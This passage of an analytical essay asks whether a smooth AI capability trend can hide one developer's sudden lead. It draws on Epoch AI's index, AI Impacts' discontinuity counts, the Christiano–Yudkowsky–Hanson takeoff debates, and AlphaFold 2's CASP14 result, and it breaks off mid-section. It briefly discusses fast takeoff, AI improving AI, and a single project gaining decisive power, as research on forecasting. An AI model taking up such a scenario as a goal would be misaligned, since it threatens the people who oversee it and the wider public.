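# Sudden leads by one developer within steady AI progress

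## How a steady trend can contain a sudden jump

Researchers who follow a technology usually plot its record, meaning the best result achieved by each date. In artificial intelligence, the result is often a score that combines many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since September 2024, the best ECI score of any model has risen in a straight line at about 14 points a year. But several companies produce the models behind that line, and the line alone doesn't show how far apart those companies are. This raises the question of whether a smooth record rules out one developer suddenly being far ahead of the rest.

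Some reassuring arguments about AI assume that rivals will always be close behind the leader, so no single developer gains much power over the others. A steady trend is poor evidence for that assumption if one developer can pull well ahead while the record keeps improving at its usual pace.

The *field trend* is the best result achieved by anyone in a field, plotted against time, and the *firm trend* is the same plot for one developer. A *local jump* is a sudden gain by one developer or system, in general or on one skill, that is much larger than expected from its past rate of progress.

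The size of a lead depends on how one measures it. The *clock lead* is the time the runner-up needs to reach the leader's present level. The *capability gap* is the distance between them in months of progress at the normal rate. If the runner-up is six months of normal progress behind the leader, the capability gap is six months. If it now starts to work at twice the normal speed, it will reach the leader's present level in three months, so the clock lead is three months.

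### Five developers on one line

Suppose five developers, A to E, each release a model every ten months, with the releases spaced two months apart. A releases in month 0, B in month 2, and so on, until A releases again in month 10. Every model scores exactly on a line that starts at 100 and rises one point a month. A's firm trend is then a staircase that stays flat at 100 for ten months and rises to 110 in a day, and the other four firm trends have the same shape. The field trend also has steps, but each is only two points high, so plotted over a few years it looks like a straight line. On the day A reaches 110, the runner-up is E at 108, so the capability gap is two months. B passes 110 two months later, so the clock lead is also two months.

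None of these ten-point steps is a local jump, since each firm always gains ten points in ten months. Now suppose C's models have always landed eight points below the line. C scored 96 in month 4, then found a better method and reached the line in month 14, at 114. It gained 18 points where its past rate would give 10, but the field trend rose only from 112 to 114, a step of the usual size. Without C's jump, the trend would have stayed at 112 for two more months, until D reached 116, and the records with and without the jump are identical from then on. Staggered releases can hide a jump of any size this way if the firm started far enough behind. C's jump is hidden because it puts C only two points in front, so a large lead could not be hidden in the same way.

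An index that averages many skills can hide a lead in one of them. Suppose the index is the plain average of 20 skills, each rising one point a month. B's release in month 12 scores 112 on nineteen of them, as the trend line requires, but a discovery has added 20 points on the remaining skill, so B scores 132 there and 113 on the index. Outsiders see a release one point better than usual, and would probably attribute it to noise or good execution. The best rival scores 110 both on the index and on that skill, so B leads the index by only three points. But no rival passes 132 on that skill until C's release in month 34, which gives B a clock lead of 22 months there.

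If B keeps the model unpublished, the field trend stays at A's 110 until C's release in month 14, and B appears to have missed a release. To avoid the attention a missed release would draw, B can publish an ordinary model at 112 on schedule and keep the stronger one for its own staff.

A sudden change in what people can do with a model can also accompany an ordinary step on the index. Suppose a model has to get all twenty stages of a task right. If it succeeds at each stage 95% of the time, it completes the whole task in about 36% of attempts. At 99% per stage, it completes about 82%. A gain of four percentage points on a test of single stages therefore turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, makes the general point that a small increase in benchmark score may be a large increase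 in capability, or the reverse.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a sudden jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Ocean liners held the record and had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were also improving gradually, but faster than ships. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909, but it had nothing like the 1,600 miles of range needed for the crossing. In 1919 a modified bomber had enough range, and it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record jumped because it reflected sixteen years of steady improvement in aeroplanes all at once. Someone could have predicted this by plotting the range and speed of aeroplanes separately, but not from the Atlantic record alone. Cyberattacks have a similar threshold because, as Epoch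 AI notes, an attacker must both find a weakness and build an exploit that uses it.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The example simplifies by using a plain average. The ECI is a statistical estimate, so a jump on one skill would change it by a different amount than in the example.

Testers run each model on only some of the available benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), and a benchmark that separates the models of one year is often too easy for the next year's. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by a method close to one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. They gave every model one number for its capability, C, and every benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

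expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. The researchers then searched for the capability, difficulty and slope values that best reproduced 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They say that no single number can capture what a model can do, and that they used one for simplicity.

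Epoch AI has since changed its fitting procedure. According to its *Methodology*, it keeps the same equation but now uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model instead of the single best guess from the older least-squares fit. Epoch publishes the mean of that range and a 90% interval around it. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. The calculation uses no release dates, so the straight line over time is a finding rather than an assumption. The intervals can be wide compared with the leads people read off the index. For o1-mini, the first model listed in Epoch's current trend, the interval runs from about 133 to 138, and at 14 points a year those five points are more than four months of progress.

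A 20-point gain on one skill may have little effect on such an estimate, partly because benchmark scores level off near 100%. In Epoch AI's fit, ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 160 should score about 96% on it. If the model's ability at such puzzles rose to 180, its expected score would be 99.9%. That gain equals the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but it raises the score by only four percentage points. Epoch also allows for random scatter around each predicted score, so one surprisingly good result counts partly as scatter. Epoch warns in its notes on the index that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score while being very capable in its own domain.

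A general capability index gives no weight to a skill that none of its benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. On that index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, was about seven months ahead of the trend.

How much an average can hide depends on whether skills rise together, and to a large extent they do. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (1 would mean identical rankings), and 0.68 when the two benchmarks came from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch acknowledges that some of this agreement arises simply because the models come from different years. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on any two tests, so a sample spanning many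 years will show high correlations whether or not the skills are closely related.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* extended the analysis by looking for the few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences in scores. One general dimension accounted for about half. A second, only borderline significant, separated out models that were good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the models at the top of it were all Anthropic's Claude models. The post suggests that the general dimension may reflect one deep ability that improves every skill, or separate skills that developers pay to improve together because customers want all of them. The distinction matters for hidden leads. If there is one deep ability, a large private advance on one skill would bring gains on the others, and the index would rise as soon as the developer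 published the model. If the skills are separate, a developer could spend heavily on one and gain twenty points on it while the others hardly changed. The post takes the Claude dimension as weak evidence for separate skills.

Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their method would detect a change of pace. They simulated data in which capabilities suddenly began to grow two, four or eight times as fast, fitted two straight lines that met at a break, and divided the later slope by the earlier one to get the *slope ratio*. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling within two to three months when the speedup affected every model, but detection took longer when it affected only a quarter of them. The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulated histories in which nothing had changed, so Ho and colleagues recommend using it with other evidence, as a prompt for further investigation.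 A speedup at a single firm among many would be harder to detect than one affecting a quarter of all models, and every model in the simulations had published scores.

On real data the same procedure found a break in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95. The trend changed for the field as a whole, and the leading developers stayed close together. Ho and colleagues put the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale. The frontier rose 0.55 units a year on that scale, so the best model was a little over four months ahead of the tenth best.

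### Counting past jumps in years of progress

Trends in a field do sometimes jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has tried to count the cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group is interested in these jumps because it argues that large shifts in power are more likely if advanced AI arrives through a large jump.

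AI Impacts measures a jump, which it calls a *discontinuity*, by how many years of progress at the previous rate arrived early. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the new machine is a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it exceeds ten years and large if it exceeds a hundred. Because this measure subtracts the elapsed years, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a jump.

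How large a jump looks depends on the growth rate assumed before it. The researchers assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly had another shape, and in doubtful cases they leaned towards exponential. On that assumption, the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size. But the largest Royal Navy warships, the only long series available, had been growing along an even steeper curve, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. AI Impacts therefore had one of its researchers judge whether each jump was a clear break from a well-established trend, and called those that were *robust*.

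The group examined 38 trends and found a jump of more than ten years in 20 of them and a jump of more than a hundred years in 15. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at over 90 kelvin. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one large, robust jump.

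That 32% is not a base rate for technologies in general. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google's image results for abrupt graphs. It then kept the cases for which it could find data. People suggested these trends largely because they suspected a jump, so the group describes its set as heavily skewed towards large jumps and treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The figures may also be slightly too low in one respect, because the group looked at some trends only for limited periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

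Discontinuities were also more common in trends for single features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. Grace found 4.6 per trend among these, counting both robust and non-robust ones, against 0.7 for all other measures. She expects narrow trends to jump more and to average out when combined, so the top speed of Volkswagens should be more erratic than the top speed of all cars. She is unsure of this, because a narrow trend that climbs smoothly can also cross a broader one from below and make the broader one jump, as aeroplanes did with Atlantic crossings. Her group mostly plotted records, which are field trends, so the count leaves out jumps by firms that had lagged behind and jumps that their makers kept secret.

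Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to estimate how often technologies jump by choosing a sample without regard to whether they had jumped. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps, or 24% of the sample, looked big to him. He guessed that a third of those twelve, or four in 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and rounded this to a 10% chance that a technology has a large, robust jump at some point in its life. If a technology does have one, he put the chance of it happening in a given year at about 1%. He raised these figures to 30% and 2% for AI, but said the adjustment was not principled.

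Critics disputed both Sempere's estimate and the idea behind it. A member of the AI Impacts project pointed out that AI Impacts' 32% is the share of already promising candidates that pass the final test, while Sempere's figure is closer to the share of all technologies that look promising in the first place. Eight technologies were on both lists, and three of them had large, robust jumps, so Sempere's guess of one third was, if anything, low. But some of his entries were as broad as robotics, and a broad category has more chances to contain a jump, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to settle much, and that when he sorted his list into broad and narrow entries, 24% of each group had big jumps.

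Another critic thought the distinction between smooth and sudden was nearly useless. He argued that with enough archives and hindsight, one can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, and that it would be better to ask whether a change was sudden for the other parties who had to respond to it. European ships had grown gradually, for example, but they were still a sudden change for the Aztecs. Sempere denied that he had smoothed anything over. He had counted radar as a jump, for instance, although engineers had improved it through many wartime versions. The objection still has force against measuring suddenness by records, and it is close to the reason for measuring a clock lead, which concerns what one party can do before another catches up.

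The yardstick also suits AI poorly because the field moves so fast that months are a more useful unit than years. At 14 ECI points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, seven times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one participant imagined a government secretly spending about $1 trillion on an AI system when the largest projects cost about $100 million. He calculated that, on the growth trend at the time, the system would have been slightly under four years ahead, too little for AI Impacts to count it as even a moderate discontinuity.

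## The argument that crowded fields advance gradually

AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, so its count doesn't measure how often they happen in a *crowded field*, where many well-funded groups pursue the same valuable goal. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that jumps should be rare in such fields. He made the argument in a dispute about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest abilities to abilities far beyond those of people. Some writers expected a small group to make a breakthrough and leave everyone else behind within days or weeks. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) instead expected progress to accelerate across many groups at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects a sudden takeoff, went through the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano in an online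 chat. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), contains most of the arguments on both sides.

### Why competition should smooth progress

Christiano's first premise is that many people will work on an obviously valuable goal and try many approaches. His second is that fields with a lot of spending and impact mostly advance gradually, by most measures. The first helps explain the second, because competitors use up the easy improvements. Suppose any competent team could halve the cost of some process with a year's work. If only one team cares about the process, the saving may go unnoticed for decades and then arrive in a single step. If fifty teams care, one has probably found it already, and the remaining improvements are small or hard to find.

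In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano also argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than the real thing, and that a worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. He therefore expects someone to build the worse version first, so that the world will already have changed by the time the better one arrives. He applies the same reasoning to investment. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for one that could only transform it, and to collect the profits in between.

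Christiano's view allows for sudden jumps by developers who are catching up, like developer C in the five-developer example, but makes it unlikely that one developer will jump far past all the others. Yudkowsky described an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about a particular training technique. Christiano expected this to happen "all the time for individual AI projects but not for sota", meaning the state of the art, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements.

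To make the prediction testable, Christiano states it in terms of the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, he gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### Reasons AI might be an exception

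Christiano accepts that this argument has failed before and names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. But there were very strong reasons to think nuclear weapons would be different, and he wants similarly strong reasons before he expects a jump in AI.

One candidate is AI that improves AI. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. Over ten thousand generations, an average of 0.999 new neutrons per neutron shrinks the population about 22,000-fold, while an average of 1.001 grows it about 22,000-fold. A tiny change in design therefore makes an enormous difference to the output. Christiano replies that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. He imagines AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again three months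 after that. That curve becomes very steep, but it has no jump. Yudkowsky answers that the mediocre system may come only a month before the great one, or an hour. They disagree about whether AI research has a threshold like the one for neutrons, and the record of ordinary technologies can't settle that.

The other candidate is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which Christiano considers the best argument on the other side. Astral Codex Ten points out that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, so large and easy gains in those abilities could go unused. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company whose sales leap when it finally opens a sales department,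 only because it had neglected something obvious for years. AI companies care a lot about making their systems useful, so they should find such gains early.

Yudkowsky accepts that AI may follow a different curve because people are trying to make it general. He still thinks the human case shows that a small design change can add many abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across one. But the example can't show how likely this is when many developers are searching for such a change. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the comparison deserves little weight.

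### Hanson's case against a single winner

Ten years before Christiano's essay, the economist Robin Hanson argued that no single AI project was likely to outrun the rest of the world. He and Yudkowsky debated it in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they held a live debate in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, and Hanson wrote a further post in 2014. Their collected volume includes Hanson's essay "Shared AI Wins".

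Hanson thinks intelligence consists largely of many tools, each good for limited purposes. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones, and that living things and industrial economies improve through many small changes. If AI works the same way, no single insight can put a project far ahead, because the project would also need many small improvements that other people are making.

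He also argues that rivals can respond to an innovation by copying it, or by offering something that complements it and sharing in the gains through trade. Open Philanthropy (2016), in notes on an interview with him, records his view that some prehistoric groups, such as early humans competing with other species, gained a decisive advantage because their rivals could do neither. For most of human history, however, he thinks others could respond fairly quickly, so innovators gained a significant but not decisive advantage. He gives the beginnings of farming and industry as examples. Even in the Industrial Revolution, when Europeans were better at producing new knowledge, they still needed to trade with people who were ahead in other areas.

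Hanson made a similar objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought that one project might come to rule the world. Bostrom drew a graph in which a single AI project rises past the combined intellectual ability of humanity, while humanity's ability stays flat. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson pointed out that humanity's line stays flat only if the project shares none of its innovations and the tools available to everyone else barely improve. Bostrom's graph is therefore right only if rivals can't copy or buy what the leader has, which Hanson disputes.

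Later developments have weakened the first part of Hanson's case, his picture of how machines become intelligent. He had some hope for Cyc, a long-running project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, concludes that Yudkowsky was obviously right to dismiss Cyc, since the most advanced AI systems don't need its knowledge. Hanson's argument about copying is much less affected, because it applies just as well to a general method that several companies can use.

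### Inventions that several people made at once

If many groups work towards the same goal, several of them should often reach the same idea at about the same time. Three well-known studies suggest that this happens.

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. The paper doesn't count inventions that only one person made, so it shows that independent duplication happens but not how common it is.

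Robert Merton's *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) reports on 264 multiple discoveries that he and Elinor Barber had examined in detail. Two people or groups had made the discovery in 179 cases, and three or more in the rest. Merton also argued that others would have made most of the discoveries with a single known author if scientists didn't drop a line of work once someone else publishes the result. That is plausible but hard to refute, since one can always say that somebody else would have made a lone discovery a little later.

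Mark Lemley (2012), a law professor, comes closer to measuring how common the pattern is. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* he reviewed the histories of famous inventions, including the telephone, the light bulb and the aeroplane, and concluded that two or more teams had made almost all of them at nearly the same time. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone with the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Lemley chose inventions for their fame, not because he already knew that several people had made them. Famous inventions tend to be ones that many people wanted, so his result applies more to the valuable goals in Christiano's premise than to inventions in general.

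These studies support the claim that rivals can usually reach the same ideas. They give weaker support to the claim that leads are short, because historians call two inventions simultaneous even when they are years apart. At the current speed of AI progress, a rival who arrived two years late would be very far behind. Rivals can also have the same idea without making it work equally well.

### Precursors and thin investment

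Yudkowsky agrees that some earlier version nearly always exists, but objects that it often does too little for anyone to see what is coming. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, but it produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled 10% as many transactions. He makes the same point about two systems from the AI company DeepMind: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. People can name the ancestors of such inventions afterwards, but that would not have helped them predict the jump.

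Christiano answered that he has no strong view about whether an earlier system contains 90% of the technology. He claims that earlier systems could do practically the same things as a powerful system, though less well. Yudkowsky counts the ingredients of an invention and Christiano counts its effects, so Yudkowsky's examples are evidence against Christiano's claim only where the effects jumped as well. Christiano replied that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of the time. He said he is surprised when research produces something worth much more than it cost, but not by a tenfold return in a case picked because it had succeeded.

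That standard would miss some of the cases Yudkowsky worries about. He expects regulation and slow adoption to keep many useful AI systems from earning much, so a developer could have a very powerful prototype whose predecessors had little effect on the economy. Christiano found this hard to believe and asked why such prototypes hadn't already appeared in other areas.

Yudkowsky also doubts the first premise, that money flows to every promising approach. He attributes this doubt to the investor Peter Thiel, who holds that innovation depends on "secrets", valuable things that could be discovered but that few people know. Yudkowsky takes Christiano's view to rule out a secret path to powerful AI on which one group spends $1 billion before anyone else has spent $100 million. He thinks the real world is less efficient than that, since companies did not have vaccine factories ready when Covid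 arrived, although fast vaccines were obviously going to be valuable. A large field can also be thinly spread. Other companies were investing billions in software, he says, but no other team of AlphaGo's size, about fifteen people with a big company's computers, was trying to build anything like it.

Christiano replied that this is what happens when a large laboratory enters a field where the best programs had come from individual programmers. He expected AI to become more crowded. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected trillions before the most powerful systems arrived. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year, because rivals would then have had no time to use up the easy gains. Companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in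 AI, so the crowded field he expected looks more likely than it did. But most of that money goes into closely related methods, and few people could still be working on an unusual approach.

Heavy spending does not always make leads short. Yudkowsky brought up the chip designer Nvidia, which Christiano said was selling its processors at about ten times their cost. Christiano thought the market had historically been too small for rivals to bother with. He predicted that Nvidia's markup would shrink and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies that benefit from AI. Nvidia instead became one of the most valuable companies in the world as spending rose, so its many rich customers and rivals did not quickly erode its lead.

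### Where a field begins and ends

In a later online exchange, a critic argued that Christiano's theory depends too much on where one draws the boundary of a field. Many people were working on flight when the Wright brothers began, if one counts balloons and airships, but few were working on heavier-than-air machines. When a small start-up beats large software companies, a defender of the theory can say that the start-up was almost alone on its particular problem, even though software as a whole was crowded. If a small group used some new "Technology X" to build very powerful AI, the defender could say afterwards that few people had been working on Technology X, though many had been working on AI.

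Like Sempere's critic, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that one can always find a smooth trend in hindsight. The commenter's example was Go. Progress may well look continuous if one plots only the strength of DeepMind's own programs in its London office over about four years, but it looked sudden to everyone outside, who had been following 54 years of research on computer Go.

Others in the exchange defended parts of the theory. One said it should be tested against the return on all start-ups together, including the failures. If they earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, that would count against the theory, but 10% would be an ordinary reward for risk. Another, like Grace, expected narrow fields to advance less smoothly than broad ones, and added that even the most successful start-ups are small compared with the world economy. The critic thought the point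 about narrow fields was sensible but noted that a few innovations matter far more than the rest. Nuclear weapons mattered enormously, even though they may have been a small jump in military technology averaged over all its branches.

I think the objection defeats any version of the theory whose defenders can decide after the jump what counts as the field, but not a version that defines the field beforehand by who was trying to reach a goal and how much they were spending on it.

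Christiano said that an uncrowded method sometimes overtakes the state of the art in something people care about a lot, but that this surprises him and accounts for a minority of progress.

### New ideas and private work

The same critic suggested that a new idea usually makes progress faster without causing a sudden jump. Turning a new kind of technology into a useful product takes a lot of work, and the first version may be only slightly better than what exists. Past trends are therefore a poor guide to progress after a big idea arrives, even if no single year looks dramatic. The critic added that the path from idea to product is shorter in software, which could make progress there less smooth.

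Christiano thought that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field nobody pays attention until it takes the lead, but in a large one people notice and invest well before that, so an observer can plot the progress of both technologies and see roughly when the new one will overtake the old. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. The aeroplanes that took the Atlantic record fit the same pattern. Another participant doubted that new ideas change the course of most trends, since some only keep an existing trend going after an older method has reached its limits. The critic still thought it would not be very surprising if a new kind of AI appeared within a decade, so progress might be predictable over one year but not over ten.

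Christiano conceded that large private projects may work for some time before they announce anything. He gave the example of a project that puts in 20 person-years before its first announcement. The people inside it have data from the whole period and can watch the system improve, while outsiders see only a jump. He thought such surprises were becoming rarer, and smaller relative to the field as it grew. But his concession means that gradual progress inside a company doesn't protect rivals who can't see it.

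If the argument is right, large jumps will come mainly where few groups had spent much on the goal, or where the leader worked in secret. Where several well-funded groups knew what they were aiming for and could see one another's results, the leader should be only a little ahead and the others should soon catch up. Christiano gives no figure for how soon, though he put even the AlphaGo jump at only a few years of progress. A long lead over strong rivals who had seriously pursued the same goal would be evidence against the argument. A fair test has to count the groups and their spending as they stood before the jump.

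## AlphaFold 2 at the 2020 protein-structure contest

Protein structure prediction allows that kind of count, because a regular contest has recorded competing groups' results since 1994. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take years of laboratory work, so researchers have tried for about fifty years to compute the shape from the sequence. In November 2020 DeepMind, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, did this far better than anyone else with AlphaFold 2.

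### How the contest keeps score

The contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), takes place every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured, or are about to measure, but have not published, so nobody can tune a program to the answers. They send the sequences to the competing groups, who usually have three weeks to return their predictions. Fully automatic programs, which CASP calls servers, have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes without knowing which group made each prediction.

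The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of most atoms). The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If 60% of the amino acids lie within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is about 84. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that a random prediction usually scores 20 to 30. Above about 50, the overall shape is normally right, and above about 75, many of the fine details are too. The highest score achievable in practice is below 100 because laboratory measurements contain errors. The organisers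 consider a prediction that scores above 90 roughly as good as an experiment.

A target is much easier if a laboratory has already measured the shape of a related protein, because a group can use that shape as a template. The hardest targets, which CASP calls free modelling, have no measured relative that a search can find, and the groups had made the least progress on them.

### The scores from 1994 to 2020

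The best overall median score was 47 in 1994 and about 60 by 2002, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, then hardly changed until 2018. Scores on the hardest targets began to improve a little earlier. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) reports best scores on these targets of around 40 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020.

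The improvement of the mid-2010s came from comparing the slightly different versions of a protein that different species have evolved. Suppose two amino acids with opposite charges touch in the folded protein. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may no longer fold unless another mutation reverses the other. Two positions that tend to change together across many species are therefore probably close together in space. For years, only about 20% of the contacts predicted this way were correct. Better statistics raised the best result to 47% in 2016, and neural networks raised it to 70% in 2018, when several groups did about equally well.

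DeepMind first entered the contest in 2018 and won. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher who entered his own program that year, measured the size of the win in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He took the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016 as one round of normal progress. The runner-up had advanced by almost exactly one round, and the first AlphaFold by about 1.8 rounds. This was an unusually large lead for CASP, but other groups were close behind in both ideas and results. Jinbo Xu, a computer scientist in Chicago, had independently arrived at one of AlphaFold's main ideas, predicting the distances between amino acids instead of only whether they touch. The assessors Abriata and Dal Peraro found in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13* that many groups had come close to atomic accuracy on twelve of the hard targets.

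No other entrant came close to AlphaFold 2 in 2020. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's account of its entry, reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4. The system scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 protein sections in the ranking and above 70 on 87 of them.

CASP ranks groups by z-scores. For each target, a group's z-score is its own score minus the average of all the entries, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The organisers drop any entry more than two standard deviations below the average, so that very bad predictions don't distort it, and calculate again. They then add up each group's z-scores over all the targets. In CASP's *TS Analysis*, the ranking for 2020, DeepMind has 244.0 and the next group, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, has 90.8. Zero is an average performance,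 so DeepMind's lead over the Baker group was much larger than the Baker group's lead over the average.

A z-score only compares groups with one another, so a small improvement could produce a large z-score if the other entries were very similar. AlphaFold 2's absolute scores rule that out. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) describes targets on which AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 and the next best method about 20, which is no better than chance. He counts AlphaFold 2 as the best on 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had been best on a third of its targets. The organisers say that another group beat AlphaFold 2 on only four. The two counts agree if DeepMind competed on about 92 targets, the number in the ranking.

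The assessors found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous contests, though AlQuraishi had wondered whether it was an easy year. Five of DeepMind's predictions scored below 70. Two were for proteins that laboratories had measured with a method often used on floppy molecules, which may have no single shape to predict. The other three were for proteins that belong to larger complexes, but AlphaFold 2 predicted each chain on its own.

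### The trend without DeepMind

The organisers published the trend both with and without the winning team, DeepMind. With DeepMind included, the best predictions scored about 95 on the easiest targets and about 85 on the hardest (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Without DeepMind, the line for 2020 is much lower but still clearly above the line for 2018. On the hardest targets, the next best predictions had a median about 25 points below DeepMind's, so somewhere in the low sixties. The automatic servers, none of which were DeepMind's, did about as well as the best groups of any kind had in 2018.

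The rest of the field had therefore caught up with the first AlphaFold and slightly passed it. If DeepMind had not entered in 2020, the contest would have looked like another good year. But by 2020 the leading university groups were using ideas from the first AlphaFold, so this comparison doesn't show how the field would have done if DeepMind had never entered at all.

How early AlphaFold 2 arrived depends on the earlier rate of progress used for comparison, as with the Great Eastern. On the hardest targets, the best score rose by almost ten points a year between 2016 and 2018. At that rate, it would have reached 87 around the end of 2021, so AlphaFold 2 was only about a year early. But the first AlphaFold produced part of that rise. AlQuraishi had expected a median between 70 and 90 in 2022, and most targets above 90 only in the late 2020s. By his forecast, the field was about eight years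 early. DeepMind (2020) quoted a biologist who thought the result had come decades before many in the field would have predicted. Apart from the biologist's impression, none of these estimates exceeds the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

The gain in points also understates the jump, because protein scientists can do much more with a prediction that scores 90 than with one that scores 60. At 60 the general shape is right, but the positions of individual atoms often are not. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's account of the contest, describes a laboratory that had spent about two years trying to work out the structure of the protein FoxB from its measurements. Starting from DeepMind's prediction, its researchers finished in a few hours.

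The jump was visible at CASP but would not have appeared in any broad measure of AI. AlphaFold 2 can't answer questions or write computer programs, so it could not be tested on the benchmarks that Epoch AI combines in its index. The jump would not have shown up quickly in company revenues either. AlQuraishi expected AlphaFold 2 to change little about drug development in the short term, because most of the cost comes in later stages.

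### A single network from sequence to structure

The first AlphaFold worked in stages. Its developers gathered related sequences from many species and summarised how strongly each pair of positions changed together. A neural network used the summary to estimate the likely distance between each pair of amino acids. A separate procedure then searched for the shape that best fitted those distances.

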